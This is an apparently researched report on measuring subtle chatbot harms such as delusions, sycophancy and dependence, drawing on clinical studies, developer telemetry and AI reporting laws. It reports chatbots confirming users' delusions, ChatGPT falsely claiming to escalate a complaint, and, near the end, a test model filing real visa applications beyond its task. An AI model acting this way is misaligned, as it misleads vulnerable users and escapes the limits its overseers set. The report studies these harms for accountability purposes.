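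Some coverage went well beyond the findings. Fortune (2026) wrote that Østergaard warned that chatbots are "designed to target those most vulnerable", whereas he argues that training on user feedback has made them too agreeable. The OECD's monitor, AIM, logged the study itself as an incident. The machine-written justification in OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) states that chatbot use "directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides". An analyst who compared AIM's entries with the Danish study would find agreement, but only because AIM's entry was based on that study.

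In the United States, clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee noticed more patients arriving with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients from December 2022 to April 2026 for words related to AI. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and read the notes to see what part AI had played. This left 73 patients in three groups:

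| | AI psychosis | Delusions about AI, no documented chatbot use | Neutral chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 28 | 28 | 17 |
| In a first psychotic episode | 17 (61%) | 8 (29%) | 3 (18%) |
| Had taken psychiatric medication before | 25 (89%) | 24 (86%) | 16 (94%) |
| Earlier psychiatric hospital stay | 16 (57%) | 22 (79%) | 14 (82%) |
| Median age | 27.5 | 36.5 | 29 |

Bergson and colleagues define AI psychosis as chatbot use that worsens psychosis. The 28 Vanderbilt patients were 0.013% of the total of 215,712, or about one in 7,700. The Danish share, about 0.07%, is five times as high, but it covers any harm to mental health. Both figures are probably too low, because doctors can record only the chatbot use they hear about. The Vanderbilt figure also understates the share among patients with psychosis, because the total includes people with other conditions.

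The finding that 61% were in a first episode attracted the most attention. With only 28 cases, the true share could be anywhere between about 40% and 80% from sampling error alone. Whether first-episode patients were at higher risk also depends on what share of all the hospital's patients with psychosis were in a first episode, which the paper doesn't report. If that share was 20%, a first-episode patient was about six times as likely as another to develop documented AI psychosis, but if it was 61%, there was no difference. The two comparison groups suggest that it was well below 61%, but they contain only 45 people.

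Co-author Julia Sheffield told Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. That would explain why they turn to chatbots, but there are more ordinary explanations. Doctors may take a fuller history when a patient first arrives with psychosis, and younger patients may use chatbots more.

A first psychotic episode can also occur in someone with a long psychiatric history. All but three of the 28 had previously taken psychiatric medication. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and set them off in a previously healthy person in only three. This is nearly the reverse of the Human Line Project's figure. Selection could explain much of the difference, because a hospital's mental health service mostly sees people who have needed treatment, while a support group for people harmed by AI attracts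 those who blame the AI.

Bergson and colleagues also had a category called "coauthor", for harmful stories that a user and a chatbot develop together over repeated exchanges. They assigned no patients to it, although many of the conversations in the chat-log study read like this. The most likely reason is that doctors' notes seldom include the conversation.

Doctors documented 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues point to the model's known sycophancy but say their study's design cannot establish causation. ChatGPT's use also grew steeply over the same period, which could explain much of the pattern.

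The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2026) has announced that it plans to work with Stanford University on a study comparing patients' chat logs with their mental health histories and treatment records. The study could show whether a patient's symptoms worsened before or after the conversations changed.

### How institutions respond

Richards and colleagues argue that incident records contain better evidence about institutions than about the technical causes of harm. News articles routinely cover who apologized, sued, investigated or proposed a law, but they seldom include the details an engineer would need to avoid repeating a mistake. The first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian is an exception. A researcher identified 24 sources of risk in it, but official investigators had published unusually full reports.

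Richards and colleagues examined the 48 incidents, out of 962, for which the AI Incident Database's editors had tagged a public response. They did not find better accountability where the responsible company could be identified. Many incidents drew few or no formal responses even though one large technology company had both built and deployed the system, while deepfakes by unknown makers prompted the strongest demands for legislation. Organizations that suffered harm also seemed to receive more substantial responses than individual users did. This evidence is tentative, and companies may have responded in ways that no editor tagged. If the difference between organizations and individuals holds, people harmed by manipulation or dependence would tend to receive less substantial responses, because they are nearly always individual users.

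Responses to chatbot-related delusions are well documented, and Moore and colleagues list several from 2025. In August, OpenAI described changes to how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. In November, seven lawsuits accused the company of harms that included dependence, delusions and suicide. In December, 42 state attorneys general demanded safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Legislators can see from this sequence that state officials were still demanding safeguards four months after OpenAI described its changes, but it gives engineers little information about why a model encouraged a delusion. It also doesn't show whether the changes worked. Moore and colleagues still found sycophancy and delusions in conversations with GPT-5, a later model, but had too little data to compare it with GPT-4o.

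### Whether anecdotes mislead more than they inform

A determined skeptic would say that press cases have done more harm than good to public understanding, because reporters have mistaken the content of an illness for its cause. People with psychosis have long worked the technology of their time into their delusions. A classic psychiatric paper of 1919 described an imagined "influencing machine" connected by invisible wires to the patient's bed. The skeptic would see chatbots as just the latest technology to appear in such delusions.

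The Vanderbilt study partly supports the skeptic's view. Half of the 56 patients in its two psychosis-related groups had delusions about AI with no documented chatbot use, much like the patients of 1919. But the older pattern does not account for the transcripts, which show real chatbots encouraging delusions with replies that an imaginary machine could not give.

The press cases correctly showed that this happens and, broadly, how it unfolds. They also helped bring about the research that confirmed it by giving Østergaard reasons to return to his hypothesis and providing participants for the chat-log study. But they were a poor guide to how often it happens, how severe it usually is and who is most at risk. Anyone relying on them alone would probably have expected more deaths and more previously healthy victims than the hospitals recorded.

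Delusions are also an unusually good example for people who defend relying on anecdotes. In 1998, a report on 12 children started a scare that a common childhood vaccine caused autism, and vaccination rates fell in Britain before large studies found no link. Researchers could run those studies because health services record who has been vaccinated. No public body keeps comparable records of who uses chatbots, how much and for what. A false alarm about chatbots could therefore last much longer, and skeptics could keep dismissing a true one.

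### Harms without a first case

Delusions were relatively easy to trace from press reports to research because relatives noticed them, psychiatrists knew what to call them, and hospitals kept notes that researchers could search. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on assessing chatbot safety, describes less obvious harms: compulsive use, disrupted sleep, withdrawal from other people, and attention that narrows around the chatbot. The press tends to mention such changes only after a crisis, though they can begin earlier.

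Some harms seem to have had no prominent press case. A manager may stop asking colleagues for criticism because a chatbot always likes her plans, or a voter's opinions may harden over a year of conversations with a chatbot that agrees with him. Neither would go to a hospital about it, and a doctor is unlikely to record such a change, or its link to a chatbot, in notes that someone could later search.

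Researchers can study such changes without waiting for a case. In the randomized trials of sycophancy, they started from a hypothesis about how chatbots behave and created the conditions to test it. But they could measure only the effects they had thought of, over a few conversations or weeks. If a chatbot slowly changes its users' judgment in a way that no researcher has predicted and no user has noticed, the best remaining evidence is probably in the conversations, most of which only the developers can examine.

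## What developers' usage data shows and what it misses

Nearly every chatbot conversation passes through the developer's servers, so the developer has records of people who never complained, sued or saw a doctor. It also has records of people who came to no harm, whom incident databases leave out. With both groups, an analyst can calculate the share of all conversations in which something went wrong. These automatically collected records, which researchers call telemetry, can include the full text of what users and the chatbot wrote.

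The conversations are private, and there are far too many for people to read. Developers therefore use language models to read them.

### How to study conversations without reading them

Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot tells a user to leave a partner after hearing one side of a quarrel. It could proceed in five steps:

1. Analysts draw a random sample of, say, a million conversations from one week, so that contented users are as likely to appear as unhappy ones.
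2. A small, cheap model discards conversations that have no bearing on the question, such as requests to fix code.
3. A larger model reads the rest and rates each one against written instructions, for example from "none" to "severe".
4. The model writes a short description of what happened in each conversation of interest.
5. Software groups descriptions with similar meanings, and a model summarizes each group without quoting anyone word for word. The analysts read only these summaries and the totals.

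Roughly, Anthropic's tool Clio groups users' conversations and shows analysts a summary of each group. The grouping provides much of the privacy, because a summary of 50 conversations reveals little about any one person. But it makes mistakes hard to find. An analyst who sees only that "users repeatedly asked whether to end a relationship" cannot tell whether the model that wrote the summary misread half of the conversations.

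### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to analyze 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from December 12 to 19, 2025. They were interested in "situational disempowerment", which occurs when a person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, in three forms:

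- Reality distortion potential means that the chatbot could give the user false beliefs. In a severe case, it confirms a delusion or supplies invented information.
- Value judgment distortion potential means that the user hands moral judgments to the chatbot. A severe case is a user who relies on it systematically to decide what is right.
- Action distortion potential means that the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on personal values, such as writing a breakup message. In a severe case, the user does this in many areas of life.

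The model also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make these outcomes more likely: treating the AI as an authority, attachment to it, reliance on it, and vulnerability. Emotional dependence falls under attachment and reliance, so the study treats it as a risk factor rather than a harm. Someone who cannot get through the day without Claude, but who has accurate beliefs and acts on their own values, would not appear in any of the three main measures.

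Severe cases were rare as a share of conversations:

| Finding | Share of conversations | Approximate number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076%, or 1 in 1,300 | 1,140 |
| Severe value judgment or action distortion potential | Each between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,300 | 150 to 1,140 each |
| Severe vulnerability | About 1 in 300 | 5,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 720 |
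| Signs that a user had taken an action at odds with their values | 0.018% | 270 |

A small share can still be a large number of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

The overall rate depends heavily on what people use the chatbot for. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential of any form. The figure was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% for health and for society and culture. If almost none of the severe reality distortion occurred in software conversations, the rate in the other conversations would be about 0.13%. A companion app, which people rarely use for programming, could have a much higher rate than Claude even if it answered personal questions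 the same way.

The summaries also describe how the conversations went wrong. A user would ask Claude to confirm a suspicion, Claude would reply with words such as "CONFIRMED", and the user would return with a larger claim. This was more common than Claude inventing facts, which it seldom did. In relationship conversations, Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", and users rarely objected. Some users asked for complete scripts for romantic messages, including how many hours to wait before replying. In one group of about 50 cases, people who had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached often regretted it at once, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

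These patterns are probably more reliable than the exact percentages. When Sharma and colleagues compared the model's ratings with human ones, more than 95% were within one level on the four-level scale. This test is lenient because a model could rate every severe case as moderate and still be within one level. The groups for reality distortion covered about 7,200 conversations rated moderate or severe, of which roughly 6,000 must have been rated moderate. If a fifth of those should have been rated severe, the number of severe cases would double. The initial screen also missed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

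### A rise in the feedback data

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so to study changes over a year, the researchers used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which the company keeps for longer. In a sample of more than 500,000 of these conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, particularly after May 2025, but stayed below 10%.

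Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 around the time the rise began. But the rise continued over several months, and a change caused only by the new models should have appeared more suddenly. Personal topics also became more common, but this cannot fully explain the rise, because the share of concerning conversations also increased within those topics.

Another possibility is that different people were leaving ratings. Suppose users rate 10,000 conversations in a month, of which 5,000 involve wrong answers or broken code and 200 (2%) have disempowerment potential. A better model then prevents 4,000 of the technical failures, and those users no longer leave ratings. The same 200 conversations now make up 3.3% of the remaining 6,000. The share has risen by two-thirds even though the chatbot behaves no worse toward anyone.

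Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations. Their data supports the claim that the conversations people rated changed, but it is weak evidence that Claude became more harmful.

### Why approval undermines complaints as a signal

In the same feedback, users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to rated conversations in general. This was true of all three forms.

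Complaint systems rely on harmed people being less satisfied than others. Here they were more satisfied, so a company that looked for problems only in thumbs-down conversations would find concerning ones at a lower rate than if it looked at all rated conversations. Complaints to regulators, lawsuits and incident reports have the same problem, because they normally require somebody to be unhappy.

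The exception was conversations in which users seemed to have acted against their values or made a moral judgment that was not their own, which users rated below average. The model identified many of these cases by expressions of regret, so the low ratings are partly a result of how the researchers found them. Users who had adopted distorted beliefs still rated those conversations above average. Complaints may therefore reveal a text message that a user regrets sending to a former partner but miss a conspiracy theory that the user still believes.

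The ratings do not prove that people like being misled. Each one covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Some people may want to be told what to do. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic uses in training to judge which replies are better. They used 360 artificial conversations designed to lead a chatbot to take over the user's judgment. Choosing the replies this model judged better did not much change how often the behavior occurred. The model therefore did not strongly reproduce the preference in users' ratings, but it did not correct for it either.

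OpenAI's experience in 2025 fits this pattern. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that one of the first signs of trouble was puzzling emails to the company's leaders in March. The senders wrote that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe, and they were not complaining about it.

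Even a user who recognizes the harm may fail to report it. Allan Brooks spent nearly a month believing, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. When he realized the truth, he told the chatbot that OpenAI needed to know. According to *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for review by the company. Brooks had good reason to think he had made a complaint, but the chatbot had no way to pass it on.

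### OpenAI's estimates of distress

OpenAI took a different approach in October 2025. It estimated how many users and messages showed signs of three problems:

| Sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
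| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

With 800 million weekly users, these percentages would mean about 1.2 million, 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

To produce the estimates, OpenAI defined each problem in detail, had outside mental health experts review the definitions, and searched real conversations for matching cases. The definition of emotional reliance covers signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. This is close to the ordinary meaning of emotional dependence, so the last row is the most relevant to subtle harm.

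The figures describe users' condition but don't measure what ChatGPT did to them. OpenAI also estimated that its latest update had reduced undesirable replies about emotional reliance by about 80% in real use. Even experts find such replies difficult to judge, and the clinicians who rated them for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

The weekly figure also doesn't show whether the same people are affected each week. If the same 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened attachment every week, the figure would describe long-term dependence in a fixed group. If different users showed these signs each week, about 0.6% would be affected over four weeks, most of them briefly and perhaps only during a bad week.

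OpenAI has since released more usage data. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) covers how often people use ChatGPT, for how many kinds of task and in which regions, but it does not estimate distress or dependence, and it excludes users under 18. OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026, according to Chakarian's article *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026).

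### Why most warnings about a rare event can be wrong

A classifier can be accurate in the usual sense and still be wrong in most of the cases it flags. Suppose that 1 conversation in 1,000 involves a certain harm. The classifier detects 90% of those conversations (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of the others (its specificity). In 100,000 conversations, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
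|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags (about 8%) are correct. A company that reported the share of flagged conversations would give a rate of about 1.1%, nearly 11 times the true one.

If the analysts know the classifier's error rates exactly, they can correct the total. They subtract the 1% false alarm rate from the 1.089% flagged and divide the result by 0.89, the difference between the 90% detection rate and the 1% false alarm rate. This gives the true figure of 0.1%. But a small error in the false alarm rate greatly changes the estimate. If the rate were really 0.9%, the same number of flags would imply a true figure of about 0.21%, more than twice as high. Analysts would need to check a very large number of harmless conversations to tell 0.9% from 1%.

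Trends are even harder to detect. If the harm became twice as common, flags would rise about 8%, from 1,089 to 1,178. An increase in the false alarm rate from 1% to 1.1% would add slightly more flags than that, even if the harm had not changed. A new model release or a new slang term that the classifier misclassifies could easily cause such an increase.

OpenAI acknowledges this problem in a footnote to its estimates, where it compares its system to a test for a rare disease. To catch a useful share of the real cases, the company has to accept some false alarms. It does not say whether it corrected the published percentages for those false alarms.

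Counting users instead of messages can make the error larger. Suppose a company counts a user as showing signs of psychosis if a classifier flags any of that person's messages in a week. If the classifier wrongly flags one message in 100,000, it would wrongly flag about 0.1% of people who send 100 messages a week, which is more than OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania combined.

Anthropic's classifier must have had a much lower false alarm rate than the one in the example. At a rate of 1%, it would have wrongly rated about 15,000 conversations as severe for reality distortion, but it gave that rating to only about 1,140. Even a rate of 0.04% would produce about 600 wrong ratings, more than half of that total. Sharma and colleagues suggest that their rates of *actual* distortion are probably a lower bound, because many affected users never mention it to the chatbot. That is plausible,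 but it holds only if the missed cases outnumber the false alarms.

If a second classifier with the same accuracy reviewed the 1,089 flagged conversations and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 81 real cases and about 10 false ones, so 89% of the remaining flags would be correct. But two similar language models may misread the same conversations, which would make the improvement smaller. Human reviewers would catch different errors, but they would have to read the chats.

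### What one conversation cannot show

Sharma and colleagues analyzed each conversation separately, partly to protect privacy, so they could not see whether a user came back the next day, made the same request every evening or stopped asking friends for advice. This is a serious gap in studying harms that build up slowly, because a model might reasonably rate each conversation as harmless.

A company could follow the same accounts over time without examining what people write. OpenAI has done this for general use and found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up. It presented the increase as a sign that people find more uses for ChatGPT, which may well be right for most of them. But a small group can raise the average a lot. Suppose 100 people each start with 10 messages a day. The average rises by 50% if everyone goes to 15, and also if five people go to 110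 and the rest don't change. The second pattern would be much more worrying, and OpenAI could let readers tell the two apart by publishing figures for its heaviest users.

Tracking individual accounts over time would still not show what happens outside the app. A user who sends 110 messages a day might be isolated or might be running a small business. Researchers also need interviews, surveys or medical records to find out which.

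### Who chooses the definitions

A company's findings depend on the questions it asks. In 2025, OpenAI and a Harvard economist classified 1.58 million messages from adults with consumer accounts, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. In its public account, *How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI said that three-quarters of conversations concerned practical guidance, information or writing, and called self-expression a niche use.

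In November 2026, an internal OpenAI document gave a different impression. It stated that about 15% of ChatGPT conversations sought life advice, according to Faisal (2026), *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, which summarizes Kashmir Hill's New York Times article "A.I. Is His Wingman". An OpenAI employee had given the document to the newspaper. Nearly half of the life-advice conversations concerned relationships or other interpersonal problems, a figure that Sky TG24's *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026) also reports.

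Both accounts may be accurate. A question about whether to forgive a sister could count as "practical guidance" in one scheme and "life advice" in the other, and people may have changed how they use ChatGPT in the meantime. But a reader of the public version would probably not have guessed that one conversation in seven was about how to live.

The leak also included a warning from OpenAI's model behavior team that ChatGPT, when giving relationship advice, could inflame a user's emotions, start analyzing before it had enough context, and give definite answers to unanswerable questions such as "Will he love me again?" Such advice closely resembles the confident verdicts on partners that Sharma and colleagues found in Claude. Guyot (2026) reports in *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils* that both companies accept that overly categorical advice can increase tension.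 The fault is less likely to be specific to one model because two companies recognize it in different products.

Together, the two sources give a rough idea of scale. If about 7% of ChatGPT conversations concern relationships, and 8% of those have moderate or severe disempowerment potential, as in Anthropic's relationships and lifestyle category, then about 560,000 of every 100 million ChatGPT conversations would be relationship conversations with that potential. The true figure could be very different, since the companies have different models, users and categories. OpenAI could measure the rate directly, but it has not published the 15% figure or the team's assessment. It told the newspaper that it was working with mental health experts on a test of how new versions answer difficult relationship questions.

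Companies have a reason to keep such findings private. After OpenAI published its estimates of distress, the AI Incident Database added an entry for them, but its editors had nothing comparable to record for a competitor that took no measurements. Ranking companies by the problems they disclose might therefore penalize the most open ones.

### Who already reads the chats

Some developers have people read users' conversations in addition to analyzing them automatically. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with whole conversations, and to criticize the chatbot's replies, partly to make it less sycophantic. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human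 review to improve its models.

A separate OpenAI team reviews disturbing chats. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with millions of messages, and a former reader named Sarah who felt as though she read people's diaries for a living. If a classifier with the error rates in the earlier example chose which conversations such a team read, about 11 of every 12 would be false alarms, so the size of the team's backlog would be a poor measure of how many people were in danger.

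These arrangements weaken a common objection to outside research, that it would expose otherwise private conversations, because contractors already see some of them. But most users probably do not know this, and the contractors' intrusion on their privacy does not justify another by researchers.

### Ways to let outsiders check

Researchers outside the companies could examine usage data in several ways, which involve different compromises:

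| Approach | What it could reveal | What it would miss | Main privacy objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company publishes totals | Broad changes in use | Most harms, and changes in any one person | Small, if every group is large |
| Outsiders design a test and the company runs it | Rates that are comparable across companies | Anything the test does not ask about | Software analyzes intimate chats without specific consent |
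| Approved researchers work on the company's systems | Classifier errors and months of use | Users of companies that refuse | More people can read the chats, and the company may keep them longer |
| Users donate their chats | Whole histories, together with interviews | People who notice no problem or prefer not to share | Friends and partners in the chats have not agreed |

Published totals are the easiest usage data to obtain. OpenAI already offers downloadable tables on topics, age groups and regions. These totals carry little risk for users, but researchers cannot identify dependence from a table of topics.

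Shared tests would add much more with little further loss of privacy. Sharma and colleagues have published their instructions for rating conversations, so another company could apply them to its own chatbot and release only the totals. Outsiders would then control the definitions, but they would still have to trust the company to draw a fair sample and report the results honestly, unless an auditor could watch the process.

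With access to the conversations themselves, researchers could find errors that don't show up in totals, but until now they have mostly needed a company's invitation. OpenAI worked with MIT on a study that surveyed more than 4,000 users, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, and a company that chooses its partners can also influence which questions they ask. Researchers could instead apply to an independent panel for access and work on secure computers, taking away only approved statistics.

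The objections to such access are serious. Removing a name does not make a long conversation anonymous if it mentions the user's job, town and illness. Stored chats can also be used for purposes nobody had in mind when they were written. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says a lawsuit could force the company to hand over a user's most sensitive conversations (Smith, 2025, *OpenAI is reading your conversations with ChatGPT*). Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI over its plans for advertising, warned that users had created an "archive of human candor" that could be used to target them (Gizmodo, *OpenAI researcher quits, warns its unprecedented archive of human candor is dangerous*).

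Deleting chats quickly is the best protection against both dangers, but it destroys the evidence of gradual harm. Because Anthropic limits storage, its researchers had to study the trend in a self-selected set of rated conversations. A compromise would be to keep long histories only for a small random group of users who had agreed to it, and delete everyone else's on the usual schedule.

Donated chats avoid the problem of consent, at least for the donor. Brooks gave Adler permission to analyze his full ChatGPT history, which was more than a million words long. When Adler ran OpenAI's safety tools on ChatGPT's messages, the tools flagged them repeatedly, which a summary of grouped conversations could not have shown. This suggests that OpenAI had the means to detect such a conversation, but it doesn't show that the company was running those tools on Brooks's chats at the time.

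But people usually donate their chat logs after recognizing a problem, as Brooks and many participants in the study of 19 users did. Chats that people post publicly are also a poor sample. The Washington Post analyzed 47,000 of them, and about 10% were emotional, according to the blogger Pascal. People may share a conversation because it is funny, useful or strange, and some may not realize that strangers can find it.

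Inviting a random sample of users to donate their chats, including those with no complaints, would reduce this bias, but the study would have to be large. If OpenAI's estimate is right, 10,000 donors would include about 15 who showed signs of heightened attachment in a given week, and fewer if the most attached users were the least willing to donate.

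## Reporting rules and designs that could record subtle harms

Researchers depend on developers to give them access to data and on users to donate their chats. Several laws now require developers to report rather than leaving the choice to them, but most require a report only after a serious event, so they miss gradual harms for much the same reason that incident databases do.

### The law in December 2026

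| Regime | Who reports | What triggers a report | Who sees it | Would gradual psychological harm count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (in practice from December 2027) | Providers of high-risk systems | A serious incident | National authorities or the EU's AI Office | Only if it seriously damaged someone's health |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident | The AI Office and sometimes national authorities | Same as Article 73 |
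| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | The state's emergency office | No |
| California's SB 243 (from July 2027) | Operators of companion chatbots | The calendar, once a year | The Office of Suicide Prevention, then the public | Only if the user expressed suicidal thoughts |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | A safety incident | A new state agency | Probably not |
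| US federal practices | Developers, voluntarily | A loss of control, or a near miss | Three federal agencies | No |

The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident by its outcome. Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, lists four qualifying outcomes: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. This wording does not restrict harm to physical health, so a psychosis that put a chatbot user in hospital could plausibly qualify. Lost friendships or misplaced confidence probably would not, however long they lasted. Manipulation banned by Article 5 might qualify as a breach of fundamental rights even if nobody fell ill.

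Under the European Union's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report once it establishes that the system caused, or is reasonably likely to have caused, the incident. The provider must normally report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that needs more time can send an incomplete report first.

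These deadlines work for a death, but a company may never become aware of dependence if it doesn't measure it. Even if it does, there is no obvious date from which to count 15 days.

The high-risk rules are also late, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on July 27, postponed them. According to the National Law Review, stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit now have until December 2, 2027, and systems built into regulated products have until August 2, 2028. The reporting duty in Article 73 is in a different chapter and kept its original date of August 2, 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and Hennis treats it as not yet in effect. A companion app would normally fall outside the high-risk areas.

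Article 72 looks more promising for recording gradual harms because it requires providers to keep monitoring a system after release, whether or not an incident occurs. But it too covers only high-risk systems, and the European Commission has until September 2, 2027 to issue guidance and a template for the monitoring plans.

The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 eight weeks after the August 2, 2025 deadline for the guidance, according to its notice *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes many terms in the definition of a serious incident as undefined or vague. Another firm's summary, A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025), presents the draft as help for providers and deployers of high-risk systems, so developers of general-purpose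 models cannot rely on it in the same way.

Those developers have a separate duty under Article 55, which is already in force and applies to models that pose "systemic risk", in practice the most powerful ones. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, explains that developers of these models must "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents without undue delay, and the Commission has stated that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Developers that signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also accepted reporting deadlines similar to those in Article 73.

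The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced and what they had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The newsletter also reports that an advisory body to the Commission was considering AI companions as a topic for future work.

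Article 55 has a gap when a companion app runs on another company's model. The app's operator sees the conversations but has no duty to report under the article, because it did not develop the model. The model's developer has that duty but may never learn that a user came to harm.

The July amendments partly help when one company makes both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The AI Office now supervises most such systems directly and can act on a complaint. A user who believed a chatbot was manipulating them could therefore prompt an investigation even if no serious incident had occurred, but they would first have to notice the manipulation.

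### American rules on frontier models and companion chatbots

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of frontier models, the most powerful AI models, to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the requirement covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that it also covers dangerously deceptive behavior by a model. A large developer that breaks the law can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O’Melveny.

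Members of the public can also report incidents, through a confidential portal linked from Cal OES's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. But the portal is for critical safety incidents, so it would not cover a parent's report that their child had stopped seeing friends in favor of a chatbot.

Even reports that qualify are not public. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that they are exempt from public-records requests and that the office sends the governor and legislature an anonymized summary once a year.

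One duty in SB 53 applies even when no incident has occurred. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. Catastrophic risk is very different from emotional dependence, but the duty shows that a legislature can require regular reports about a risk before anyone has been hurt.

California's SB 243 comes closest to covering subtle harms. It applies to operators of companion chatbots. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* describes these chatbots as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. From July 1, 2027, each operator must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which must post the data online. The enacted bill, the California Legislature's *CA SB243*, also lets people sue if an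 operator's failure to comply injures them.

But the reports will contain very little. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*, an operator must report how many times it referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year and describe its procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts. It does not have to estimate how many users are emotionally dependent, so a user who talks to a companion for six hours a day but never mentions suicide will not affect the figures.

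The number of referrals will also be hard to interpret. Suppose an operator reports 10,000 in one year and 20,000 in the next. Its users may have become more distressed, or it may have twice as many users, or software that detects distress more readily. One person who receives 40 referrals also counts the same as 40 people who receive one each.

California added more chatbot laws in September 2026, including limits on chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Such limits could reduce dependence, but without figures on how long people use chatbots, nobody outside the companies could tell whether the limits worked.

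New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 more than SB 243. It defines frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them, and it requires their developers to report incidents. It also created an agency called DIGIT to monitor those incidents and enforce the law. The act is concerned with critical harms, so it probably would not cover a companion app's effect on lonely users. Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

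The federal government began its own process in October 2026. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put a defense official in charge of designing a procedure. Three agencies, including the National Security Agency and the federal standards institute NIST, then published voluntary practices for training and testing AI agents.

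Those practices center on the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls or human oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. For example, a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice form found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications.

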